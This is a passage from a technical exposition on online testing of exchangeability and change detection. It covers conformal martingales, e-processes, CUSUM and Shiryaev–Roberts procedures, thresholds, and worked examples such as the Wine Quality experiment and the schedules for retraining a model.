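$$f_\epsilon(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon = -1,\ 0,\ 1.$$

The account with $\epsilon = -1$ bets on small p-values, the one with $\epsilon = 1$ bets on large ones, and the third does not bet. For every new p-value:

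1. Take a share $J$ from each account, usually 1%, and divide the total equally among the three.
2. Multiply each account by its $f_\epsilon(p_n)$.
3. Add up the accounts to get $M_n$.

The table shows what happens with $J = 0.01$ if the first two p-values are both 0.1.

| | Bets on small | Does not bet | Bets on large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| After the first 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 1 |
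| After sharing 1% | 0.465 | 0.333 | 0.201 | 1 |
| After the second 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.333 | 0.121 | 1.106 |

The first p-value leaves the total capital unchanged because the gain in one account cancels the loss in another. But it shifts money to the account that bets on small p-values, so the second p-value increases the capital by about 10%. A single step can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, and even if every p-value were 0, the capital would need 15 observations to reach 100.

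Step 1 keeps some money in every account. Without it, an account that had lost for a thousand steps would have almost nothing left to bet with when the data changed in its favour. But step 1 also keeps moving money into losing bets, so the capital tends to shrink when nothing changes. If a change comes late, the capital may then take a long time to recover. Procedures such as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts address this problem.

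### What the score can reveal

The p-values contain only what the conformity score measures. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure:

- The error $y - \hat y$ is a good score if the model starts to predict consistently too high or too low.
- The absolute error $|y - \hat y|$ is better if the errors grow in both directions. The signed errors would then give p-values near both 0 and 1 with an average still close to 0.5, and the Simple Jumper would earn nothing.
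- The distance from the new patient to the nearest patient in the training data doesn't use $y$ at all. It can detect new kinds of patients, but not a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.
- A constant score makes every p-value equal to $\theta_n$, so the test has no power.

A score based on a model's errors may not react to new kinds of patients if the model predicts equally well for them. Vovk and colleagues, like Harel and colleagues before them, consider this an advantage when deciding whether to retrain. An analyst who wants to detect any change in the inputs should use the distance instead.

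Detection also depends on the betting rule. If the data alternate between zero and one and the score is the value itself, the p-values soon alternate between the lower and upper halves of [0, 1]. The Simple Jumper barely profits, because it tends to repeat its last successful bet. A rule that bets on each p-value falling in the opposite half from the last would win almost every time.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced conformal test martingales in 2003 and tried them on the USPS collection of handwritten digits. With the images in their original order, the capital of one martingale grew from 1 to more than $10^{18}$. If the data were exchangeable, the probability of such growth would be below $10^{-18}$, so the original order is not exchangeable.

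A single change provides limited evidence, because later observations are increasingly compared with others that also came after the change. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary observations come before a change, and that every later score is higher than all of theirs. The first new p-value lies between 0.999 and 1. After 1,000 new observations, the p-values are spread between 0.5 and 1, and after 9,000, between 0.1 and 1. Vovk and colleagues saw some martingales stop growing because the new distribution had become the normal one.

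### Why the bettor must not see the data

Ramdas and colleagues proved that betting directly on binary observations, which would seem simpler than betting on ranks, can never make a profit if the bettor sees the full history and the bets are fair under every exchangeable distribution.

A short argument shows why. Let $M$ be the capital after some coin tosses, and let it become $M_H$ if the next toss is heads and $M_T$ if it is tails. Independent tosses of any coin are exchangeable, so the bet must not favour the bettor for any probability of heads $p$:

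$$p\,M_H + (1-p)\,M_T \leq M \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Letting $p$ approach 1 gives $M_H \leq M$, and letting it approach 0 gives $M_T \leq M$. The capital therefore can't rise, whichever way the coin lands. This is true even if half of the first thousand tosses were heads, because a coin with $p = 0.999$ could also have produced those tosses, although with a tiny probability, and the bet has to be fair for that coin as well.

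Ramdas and colleagues prove more generally that a bet fair under two distributions remains fair when the data switch from one to the other partway through, even if the switch depends on earlier observations. They use the term fork-convex for a set of distributions that contains all such switches. Switching coins before every toss can approximate any distribution of binary sequences. A bet that is fair for every coin is therefore fair under every violation it was meant to detect.

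This result does not apply to conformal martingales because the bettor sees only the p-values. Suppose the coin is fair, and let the score be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then $p_2$ exceeds 0.5 with probability 75% if the first toss is tails and 25% if it is heads. Someone who had seen the first toss could make money from this even though the tosses are IID. But the conformal bettor has seen only $p_1 = \theta_1$, a random number unrelated to the toss, and $p_2$ is uniform given $p_1$. The added randomness is essential because it hides the observations from the bettor.

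The restriction also applies to stopping. If the analyst uses the raw data to decide when to stop, the expected final capital may exceed 1, so the capital is no longer a valid e-value. The alarm rule's false-alarm guarantee still holds, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital ever reaches the threshold.

### An e-process that uses the full history

Ramdas and colleagues also found a test for binary data that lets the bettor see all the data so far. For every possible coin, the bettor plays a separate game that is fair only for that coin, and the test uses the lowest capital across these games. If the true coin has probability $p$ of heads, the lowest capital is no larger than the capital in the game against $p$, which has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the bettor stops. The lowest capital is therefore an e-process. It is not a martingale for every coin,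 so the impossibility result does not apply.

In every game, the bettor's forecasts come from the same mixture of Markov chains. With $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros among the first $t$ observations, the worst capital is

$$R_t = \frac{\text{probability of the sequence under the mixture}}{(n_1/t)^{n_1}\,(n_0/t)^{n_0}}.$$

The denominator is the highest probability that any coin gives to the sequence. The mixture resembles the one in Vovk's batch test but gives more weight to extreme transition probabilities.

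The e-process reaches 3.8 for the sequence 0000011111 and 34.5 for 0101010101, compared with 5.0 and 25.2 for Vovk's exact batch e-values. His cruder version, which is closer to $R_t$, gave only 0.84 for the first sequence because it divides by 1/252. The online test can divide by $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$ because it tests only sequences that could continue forever and stay exchangeable, which a shuffled deck could not.

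When the data follow a Markov chain, $R_t$ grows exponentially, except in special cases such as a chain that gets stuck at one value. The capital eventually grows by about 45% per observation if the chain switches with probability 10% at every step, but by only about 2% if it switches with probability 40%. Not knowing the transition probabilities also reduces the capital by roughly a factor of $t$, so reaching 20 takes roughly 400 observations in the second case.

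Like the batch version, the e-process misses the pattern 00110011…, on which it falls to zero. Ramdas and colleagues suggest several extensions:

- Chains that depend on the last two values would detect this pattern. They have more unknown probabilities, which raises the cost from about $t$ to about $t^2$.
- The bettor can divide the capital between chains with different lengths of memory. With the weights they propose, the share for chains with two steps of memory is about 15%, so it costs a factor of less than 7.
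- The numerator can use any forecasting method, even a complicated machine-learning model, provided that each forecast uses only past data. The test stays valid however bad the forecasts are, but its power then has no general guarantee.

They also tried the original e-process on data that are not Markov. They simulated 5,000 independent tosses with a 10% chance of a one, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. $R_t$ declined slowly before the change but was above $10^{20}$ by the end.

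This works because a change in frequency looks like dependence when the two halves are pooled. Ones are rare in the first half and common in the second, so a one usually comes from the second half, where the next value is more likely to be a one too. In the pooled data, the chance of a one is 34% after a one and 22% after a zero. A Markov chain can reproduce this difference, which no single coin can.

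If the second coin continued forever, the first 5,000 tosses would matter less and less, and $R_t$ would return to zero. An analyst who stopped very late would have no evidence left and couldn't report the highest past value as if it were the current capital. But the reciprocal of the highest value is a valid p-value, and Ramdas and colleagues give a formula that converts the highest value into a smaller e-value that never declines. In the simulation, this e-value is about $10^{17}$.

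The e-process clearly rejected exchangeability for a record of wet and dry days in north London from 2007 to 2019. Its main limitation is that it needs observations with only a few possible values.

### Betting on pairs

Saha and Ramdas proposed a test in 2023 that also works for continuous measurements. For each successive pair of observations, the bettor sees the two values without their order and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, both orders are equally likely whatever the distribution and the earlier observations, so even odds are fair.

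Suppose zeros and ones follow a Markov chain that switches value with probability 10% at each step, and the last value was 0. If the next pair contains one 0 and one 1, the order is 01 with probability 90%. A bettor who knows the switching probability multiplies their capital by 1.8 if 01 appears and by 0.2 if 10 appears. If the two orders were equally likely, the average multiplier would be 1.

This bettor sees almost everything, and the impossibility result doesn't apply because the bets are on pairs rather than single observations. However, the bettor can stop only after a complete pair. A bigger drawback with binary data is that pairs such as 00 and 11 have no order to bet on. In the example, only one pair in ten is mixed, so the capital grows by about 2% per observation, compared with 45% for the e-process. With continuous data, nearly every pair has two different values. If neighbouring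 measurements are similar, the bettor can predict that the value closer to the previous measurement came first.

Pairwise betting is poor at detecting a single change in otherwise independent data. The two members of a pair have the same distribution unless the pair straddles the change, so only a straddling pair can provide evidence of the change. Conformal martingales are much better suited to this problem because they compare each new observation with all the earlier ones.

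### Bets on more than the average

The Simple Jumper has a gap of its own, since it can earn only if p-values tend to be too high or too low. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, fills it by replacing the straight betting lines with curves called shifted Legendre polynomials. The polynomial of degree 1 gives the Simple Jumper, in a version with five accounts. Degree 2 gives the betting functions

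$$f_\epsilon(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(6p^2 - 6p + 1),$$

with $\epsilon$ between −0.5 and 0.5. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.02 or 0.98 multiplies the account by 1.44, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.75. The account therefore grows when p-values pile up at both ends, as they do when a model's errors become larger in both directions. In a simulation with such p-values, whose average remained exactly 0.5, the degree-2 bets grew exponentially while the Simple Jumper lost money.

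Bets of degree 3 and 4 respond to more complicated shapes. Jerzy Neyman used the same polynomials for a batch test in 1937 and thought that degrees above 4 would rarely be needed.

Since an analyst rarely knows which degree will be needed, Hallberg Szabadváry combines several. Five settings for each of four degrees make 625 combinations, each of which receives only 1/625 of the redistributed money, so the best combination starts with very little after a change. A method that needs less computation adjusts each degree separately, which takes 20 accounts, and then combines the four resulting bets into one. The study's only real dataset was Wine Quality, with red wines followed by white ones. On this dataset, the second method reached about $10^{50}$ with degrees 1 and 2, compared with $10^{39}$ for degree 1 alone and $10^{10}$ for degree 2 alone, so most of the evidence was still in the average.

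The composite version removes the need to choose $J$. It averages the capital of five bettors with values of $J$ from 0.0001 to 1. When $J = 1$, the accounts are equal before every bet, so gains and losses cancel and that bettor's capital stays at 1. The average can therefore never fall below 0.2. With $J = 0.01$ alone, the capital of the degree-1 bettor fell to about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ on shuffled wines.

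### Learning the bet from past p-values

The bettor can also learn the shape of the bets from earlier p-values. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins and bets that past frequencies will continue. With ten bins, if 8 of the first 20 p-values fell into the lowest bin, the next p-value in that bin multiplies the capital by

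$$10 \times \frac{8 + 0.5}{20 + 5} = 3.4.$$

Adding half a count to every bin ensures that an empty bin doesn't wipe out the capital.

This method adapts slowly after a long quiet period. Suppose 5,000 uniform p-values come first, and then 15 of the next 50 fall into one bin. The 5,000 old values dominate the frequencies, so another p-value in that bin multiplies the capital by only about 1.02. A bettor who had started at the change would multiply their capital by 2.8.

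Ding and colleagues therefore start a new bettor at every time step and divide the initial capital between them. If the analyst plans to monitor $T$ observations, each bettor receives $1/T$. For $T = 10{,}000$, the bettor who starts at the right moment has to multiply their capital by 10,000 to bring the total back to 1, which takes 189 observations at 5% growth per observation. The computing time grows with the square of $T$.

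Restarting the bets doesn't restart the ranks, so the evidence from one change remains limited. Ding and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of missing a change, for an ideal bettor who knows the exact distribution of the p-values. If $\tau$ observations come before the change and $n$ after it, this probability is at most

$$2\sqrt{c}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\cdot\frac{\tau n}{\tau + n}\right),$$

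where $c$ is the alarm threshold and $\Delta$ is the distance from 50% of the probability that an old score exceeds a new one. For normally distributed scores that shift by one standard deviation, $\Delta = 0.26$. With a threshold of 20 and 1,000 observations on each side of the change, the bound is about 0.2%. If only 100 observations come before the change, the bound stays above 1 however long monitoring continues, so it guarantees nothing.

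### Thresholds below 1/α

Ville's inequality holds for every fair bet, which makes its threshold higher than most bets need. The theorem in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how much is lost. For a fair bet, a threshold $b$ and at most $N$ observations,

$$1 = b\,P(\text{the capital reaches } b) + V + R.$$

Here $V$ is the expected amount by which the capital overshoots $b$, counted as zero if the capital never reaches $b$, and $R$ is the expected capital on paths that stay below $b$. Ville's inequality omits both.

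The coin example from the first section shows how large the loss can be. A sceptic multiplies the capital by 1.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Suppose the plan allows at most ten tosses. The capital can reach 20 only if the first nine tosses are all heads, which happens to a fair coin with a probability of 0.2% rather than the permitted 5%. Almost all of this gap is due to $R = 0.96$. For this kind of bet, $R$ is also the probability of missing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises the false-alarm probability to 3.9%, still below 5%, and raises the power from 4% to 27%. The inherited record of seven heads and one tail, with its e-value of 6.3, would then lead to a rejection, but only if the original plan had set the ten-toss limit.

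For conformal martingales, a computer can estimate such thresholds without knowing anything about the data, since the p-values are always uniform under exchangeability. Ding and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Fix the betting rule and the number of observations $T$.
2. Generate many sequences of $T$ uniform random numbers, for example 999. Run the bets on each sequence and record the highest capital.
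3. For a 5% test, use the 950th smallest of these 999 maxima as the threshold, and raise an alarm if the real capital exceeds it.

Under exchangeability, the real path is one more random path, so the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, as in a permutation test. Halving the threshold also triggers the alarm about 14 observations earlier if the capital grows by 5% per observation after a change.

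The simulated threshold is valid only up to $T$. If the analyst monitors for longer, the false-alarm probability can exceed 5%. De la Peña and colleagues show how to check a threshold $b$ for unlimited monitoring by adding $R/b$ to the probability of reaching $b$ by time $N$. The sum is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching $b$. The threshold can't be lowered as much for unlimited monitoring. If the coin is fair, the bettor's capital shrinks to zero in the long run, so $R$ vanishes and only the overshoot allows a threshold below 20. One toss multiplies the capital by at most 1.4, so the threshold for a 5% test can't be lower than $20/1.4 \approx 14.3$.

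They also show that the threshold can be reduced if the capital never falls below some minimum $m$, because the probability that it ever reaches $b$ is then at most $(1 - m)/(b - m)$. Hallberg Szabadváry's composite bettor always keeps at least 0.2, so its 5% threshold falls from 20 to 16.2, without any simulation or limit on the length of monitoring.

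## What does online testing gain and lose against batch testing?

An online test lets the analyst stop at any time, but a batch test usually has more power at the planned sample size. If the analyst intends to keep checking, the alternative to an online test is a series of batch tests.

### Repeating a batch test

If an analyst tests each day's data against a fresh reference sample at the 5% level and the distribution never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 20 days and 99.4% after 100 days. The 20-day figure is the same as for testing 20 independent features once.

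Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far raises the false-alarm rate more slowly than testing each day's data separately, because successive tests share most of their observations. For the mean of normal data, 20 equally spaced two-sided tests produce at least one false alarm about 25% of the time. The probability still approaches 100% if the analyst never stops testing.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate of repeated tests at or below 5%, but it reduces power. With 20 tests, each has to run at the 0.25% level. A one-sided test that had 80% power at the 5% level then has 37%, and it needs about 2.2 times as much data to regain 80%. If the number of tests has no limit, the analyst can run test number $k$ at the level $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these levels add up to 0.05. The hundredth test then has a level of 0.000005 and needs 4.5 times as much data as an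 uncorrected test to reach 80% power.

Separate daily tests also waste weak evidence, because each one ignores the evidence from earlier days. A bettor whose capital triples on each of three days ends with 27 times the starting amount, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, although no single day's gain would be.

### The price of stopping at any time

Suppose measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their mean from 0 to 0.25. An analyst who knows both means can plan an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. The analyst can also test by betting. After each measurement, the analyst multiplies the capital by the ratio of the measurement's probability density with the fault to its density without the fault, and rejects the hypothesis of no fault when the capital reaches 20. The table gives the approximate power of both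 tests when the fault is present from the start.

| Measurements | Batch test planned for this number | Online test, by this number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 28% |
| 100 | 80% | 64% |
| 200 | 97% | 90% |

The batch column lists three plans, and the analyst has to choose one before seeing any data. The online column shows a single test, which needs 100 measurements on average but stops within about 77 half the time.

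If the data run out before the capital reaches 20, the analyst can recover some of the lost power. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method in which the analyst draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and rejects if the final capital is at least $20U$. With a final capital of 6.3, the analyst would reject with probability 31.5%. The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%, although some analysts may not want the result to depend on a random number.

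A batch test can also use data from both sides of a suspected change. If a hospital learns in June that a supplier replaced its sensors on 1 March, it can compare 1,000 measurements from February with 1,000 from March. An online detector has to evaluate the first March measurements before the later ones exist. A conformal martingale also compares each new measurement with earlier ones, which increasingly come from March themselves, while the batch test keeps the two months separate.

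### Two ways to count false alarms

The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the probability that a detector ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed.

No detector can have both a PFA below 1 and a finite ARL. If the PFA is 5%, the detector never raises a false alarm in 95% of cases, so the average time to a false alarm is infinite. A detector with a finite ARL is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

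Limiting the probability of a false alarm (PFA) makes sense when a false alarm would have serious consequences. When an engineer can easily check an occasional alarm, a large but finite average run length (ARL) is enough. A service that handles 1,000 cases a day with an ARL of 10,000 cases has its first false alarm after ten days on average.

A detector with a large ARL can still raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at the first observation half the time, and at observation 20,000 otherwise, has an ARL of about 10,000. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) therefore proves a second guarantee for its detectors. If the required ARL is $\gamma$, the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the probability of a false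 alarm within the first 100 observations is at most 1%.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The simplest online rule, which Vovk and colleagues call the Ville procedure, raises an alarm when the capital $S_n$ reaches a threshold $c$. It limits the probability of a false alarm (PFA) to $1/c$, but it is slow to detect a shift if the capital has shrunk during a long period without one.

Two older procedures avoid this problem by measuring growth from later starting points. E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure followed in the 1960s. Applied to a martingale that never reaches zero, they use the statistics

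$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \text{ (CUSUM)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi_n = \sum_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \text{ (Shiryaev–Roberts)},$$

and raise an alarm when the statistic reaches $c$. The ratio $S_n/S_i$ is the current capital of someone who joined after observation $i$ with 1 and copied every later bet. CUSUM uses the most successful of these people, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up their capital.

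The table shows a martingale that loses half its capital twice and then gains 50% three times.

| Observation | Multiplier | Capital $S_n$ | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 3.38 | 9.66 |

The original bettor is still losing after five observations, while both statistics already reflect the recent gains.

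The average run length (ARL) of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is at least $c$. Before each observation, a new bettor joins with a capital of 1, and fair bets don't change the expected total capital, so the expected total after $n$ observations is $n$. The procedure raises an alarm only when the total reaches $c$, so the average time to the alarm is at least $c$. CUSUM has the same guarantee because its statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

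An e-detector is a statistic whose expected value when there is no shift is at most the expected number of observations, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. It receives a new unit of capital at every step and guarantees a minimum average run length (ARL), the expected time to a false alarm, whereas an e-process starts with a single unit and can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm (PFA).

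*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) recounts proofs that, when the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM minimises a worst-case delay for a given ARL, and Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal in a related sense as the ARL grows. Both results use the exact likelihood ratio, which an analyst rarely knows but can estimate with a trained classifier. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) does this to detect changes in the prevalence of dengue fever, and proves that its method is asymptotically optimal if the estimated ratio converges to the true one.

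Volkhonskiy and colleagues instead combined CUSUM with conformal p-values, which do not require known distributions. In their simulations of a change in the mean of a normal distribution, detection delays were not much longer than those of the optimal procedures.

In *Conformal e-prediction for change detection*, Vovk (2020) replaces the conformal p-values with e-values, which need no added random numbers. Each bet must ignore the order of the earlier observations, so the bettor can't adapt to recent p-values. The frequency of false alarms is at most $1/c$ in the long run, but there is no result on how quickly the method detects a change.

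The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks a classifier's error rate since the start of a data stream and reports drift when the rate rises about three standard deviations above its lowest level. If the rate was 10% over the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 16%, DDM needs about 500 more cases to report drift. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent values, splits it in two at many different points, and drops the older part if the two averages differ too much. DDM's three-standard-deviation rule does not limit the probability of false alarm (PFA). ADWIN's standard guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but many can still occur over a long stream.

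### The Wine Quality experiment

Vovk and colleagues tested the Ville, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures on a change from white wines to red, using a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. A model had to predict each wine's quality rating from eleven measurements, such as alcohol and residual sugar.

In the first experiment, they set aside 1,599 white wines and divided the other 3,299 into three parts. They trained a model on two parts, then ran the Simple Jumper on the remaining part, followed by either the red wines or the white wines they had set aside. Repeating this with each part held out gave three martingales. With a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the model and the signed error as the score, the capital rose sharply soon after the first red wines and reached about $10^{70}$. When only white wines followed, it shrank.

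With the absolute error as the score, the capital grew more slowly, and one martingale stopped growing about 900 red wines after the change. By then almost half of the wines in the sequence were red, and large errors no longer stood out.

In the second experiment, Vovk and colleagues measured the delay by training a model on 1,000 white wines and running each procedure on 1,000 other white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections. The thresholds were 100 for Ville, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm.

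| Score | Model | Ville | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training wine | none | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error | Neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error | Random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed error | Nearest neighbour | 92 | 93 | 86 |
| Signed error | Support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute error | Neural network | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute error | Nearest neighbour | 192 | 188 | 172 |
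| Share of trees predicting no more than the true rating | Random forest | 199 | 196 | 177 |
| Absolute error | Random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The choice of score affected detection speed far more than the choice of procedure. The distance score was the fastest, and it doesn't use the ratings. For every model, the absolute error took longer than the signed error, which suggests that the models' errors on red wines tended to have the same sign. With support vector regression and the absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines.

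The three procedures took similar times to detect the change because it came early. In simulations without a change, the Simple Jumper's median capital after a million observations was $10^{-1720}$, a loss of about 0.4% per observation. At that rate, about 2% of the starting capital is left after 1,000 white wines, so the Ville procedure needs roughly 5,000-fold growth to reach 100 times the starting capital. CUSUM needs at most 10,000-fold growth, and Shiryaev–Roberts needs roughly 4,000-fold because it adds up the growth from many starting points.

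The procedures would differ more if the change came later. After a million ordinary observations, the Ville procedure would need at least 9,800 observations from after the change to recover its losses, even if every bet won the maximum of 50%. CUSUM would still need to grow at most 10,000-fold to raise an alarm. The experiment therefore doesn't show the main advantage of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. It also covers only one abrupt change in one dataset. All the scores except the distance require each wine's true rating immediately.

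### When to retrain

Vovk and colleagues turn these procedures into two schedules for retraining a model. Both schedules begin with three martingales, built as in the first wine experiment, and the analyst retrains when at least two reach 100. If nothing changes, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The expected number that do is therefore at most 0.03, and the chance that at least two do is at most 1.5%.

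The schedules differ in how they handle later changes:

- The variable schedule also retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach $C$, the number of observations for which the analyst wants the model to last.
- The fixed schedule retrains at a planned time, or earlier if two CUSUM statistics reach a threshold found by simulation. For a planned life of one million observations, the threshold is 400,000. The total chance of retraining early without a change is at most 3%.

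The variable schedule is hard to plan around. In simulations with $C$ set to one million, a single Shiryaev–Roberts statistic raised a false alarm after 1.125 million observations on average, but a quarter of the alarms came within 320,000 observations and another quarter came after 1.56 million.

Both schedules also have a gap between the early period, when the Ville procedure works well, and the late period, when a threshold of several hundred thousand is reasonable. Vovk and colleagues suggest filling this gap with a CUSUM threshold that rises with time, equal to $4n$ at observation $n$. In their simulations over a million observations without a change, this rule raised a false alarm 0.8% of the time. They estimate that it is faster than the Ville procedure after about 1,000 observations and faster than the fixed CUSUM threshold until about 100,000.

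They also suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches, so that harmless patterns within a batch don't trigger an alarm. To decide which data to retrain on, analysts can run a martingale backwards from the most recent observation until it detects a change. Programmers should update the ratios directly, because in a simple implementation the Simple Jumper's capital became too small for the computer to represent after nearly 200,000 observations, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic was wrong from then on.

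### How long does detection have to take?

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that an ordinary conformal martingale can have a detection delay proportional to $T$, the number of observations before the change.

One example uses a fixed bet on large p-values. The logarithm of the test's capital falls by 0.041 per observation on average before the change, and can rise by at most 0.459 per observation afterwards. Even if every later bet won the maximum, recovering the loss would take about 9% as many observations as came before the change ($0.041/0.459$). If the change comes after 100,000 observations, the test needs at least about 9,000 more to recover.

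Combining several bets doesn't always solve the problem, even with CUSUM. Suppose the capital is split between one account for cautious bets on small p-values and another for bold bets on large ones. Both accounts lose money before the change, but the bold one loses it faster. After 10,000 observations, its share of the total is typically below $10^{-100}$. CUSUM measures growth from a later time but keeps this division of the capital, so almost no money is on large p-values when they begin to appear. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay for such a combination can be at least of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the required ARL.

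These examples show what can happen with poor bets. The Simple Jumper avoids the second problem by moving money between accounts at every step. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that, with a sufficiently rich set of bets, an ordinary martingale needs only slightly more than $\sqrt{T \log T}$ observations, up to a constant factor. For $T = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{T \log T}$ is about 300.

Their own method starts a new bettor at every observation, with a fresh division of the capital. If $M_{k,t}$ is the capital at time $t$ of a bettor who started at time $k$ with 1, the detector uses

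$$\sum_{k \leq t} w_k M_{k,t}.$$

The detector can control the probability of a false alarm (PFA) if the weights $w_k$ add up to at most 1, and the average run length (ARL) if every weight equals 1. Ding and colleagues' restarted bettors, described in the previous section, require monitoring to have a planned end. This detector can run forever because its weights can shrink slightly faster than $1/k$, which gives them a finite sum.

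The bettor who starts just after the change has a weight of roughly $1/(T \log^2 T)$ and has to make up for this small share. With the best possible bets, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one. The delay is therefore about

$$\frac{\log T + 2\log\log T + \log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(P^{(2)}, P^{(1)})}.$$

For large $T$ the first term dominates, so the delay is $\log T/\mathrm{KL}$. If the detector must instead keep the ARL at or above $\gamma$, the delay is $\log\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$.

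If the average of a normal distribution rises by 1.2 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.72. With $T = 10{,}000$ and a PFA of 5%, the full formula gives about 23 observations, and the first term alone gives 13. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no valid detector can improve on the first term for changes that come late in a long stream.

These results rely on several assumptions:

- All observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it.
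- The change is abrupt, and $T$ grows without limit.
- The KL divergence is finite, so the new data contain no values that were impossible before.
- The conformity score keeps all the information that distinguishes the two distributions. If it loses some, the KL divergence of the scores replaces that of the data and the delay is longer.

The analyst doesn't know which scores will become more common, so the method estimates this from a histogram of recent p-values. It then reorders the ranks so that the most common become the largest, and bets on large p-values. It can learn only from earlier p-values, because learning from the observations themselves would break the false-alarm guarantee. For example, a score of 1 for any value not seen before and 0 for all others would rank each new continuous measurement highest, even in IID data.

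The learning step has no effect with a dataset of any realistic size. The formula for the number of histogram bins gives a single bin until the stream has more than $10^{111}$ observations, and with one bin the order of the ranks doesn't change. An analyst could use more bins without losing the false-alarm guarantee, but the delay theorem would no longer apply.

### What the simulations show

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated a simpler version with a fixed score and a fixed bet. The mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations after $T$ observations, and monitoring continued for another $5T$. They ran 50 streams for each $T$ and limited the probability of a false alarm to 5%. The ordinary martingale detected no change in any setting in the table, and the restarted version did much better.

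| Observations before the change | Restarted version: detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | no alarm |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 |

The median delay hardly changes between 500 and 2,000, as the theory predicts. The poor result at 250 fits the limit, described in the previous section, on how much evidence a single change can provide. In 1,000 streams of 2,000 observations without a change, the restarted version raised a false alarm in 0.1% of them and the ordinary version in 0.3%, both far below the permitted 5%.

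The comparison exaggerates the benefit of restarting. The bet multiplies the capital by $0.15\,p^{-0.85}$, which is very large for tiny p-values but typically loses about 65% of the capital per ordinary observation. (It profits from a rise in the average only if the p-values count larger scores instead of smaller ones.) The Simple Jumper loses 0.4% per ordinary observation, so it would have recovered much sooner. Nobody has yet compared the restarted method with the Simple Jumper's CUSUM in these simulations.

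Restarting also needs more computation. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts update one number per observation, while the full version of the restarted method updates about $t^2/2$ accounts at observation $t$, or 50 million at observation 10,000.

### Why waiting may not help

A detector that limits the probability of false alarm (PFA) without knowing the original distribution cannot guarantee that it will detect a change that comes after only a few observations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this holds no matter how much data follows the change.

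Suppose that a clinic has seen 100 patients, and that from then on one patient in 1,000 has a new disease. If the clinic had opened after the disease arrived, its records would be an IID sequence, and a detector with a PFA of 5% would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. The actual records differ from that sequence only in the first 100 patients, each of whom can change the probability of an alarm by at most 0.1 percentage points. The detector therefore has at most a 5% + 10% = 15% chance of ever raising an alarm, however many patients the clinic sees.

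Larger changes are easier to detect, but the probability of detection stays below 1 unless the new data contain values that were impossible before. Batch tests have the same limit because new data provide no further information about the old distribution. The analyst can get around this limit only by collecting a larger reference sample before the change.

### One two-sample test in batch and online form

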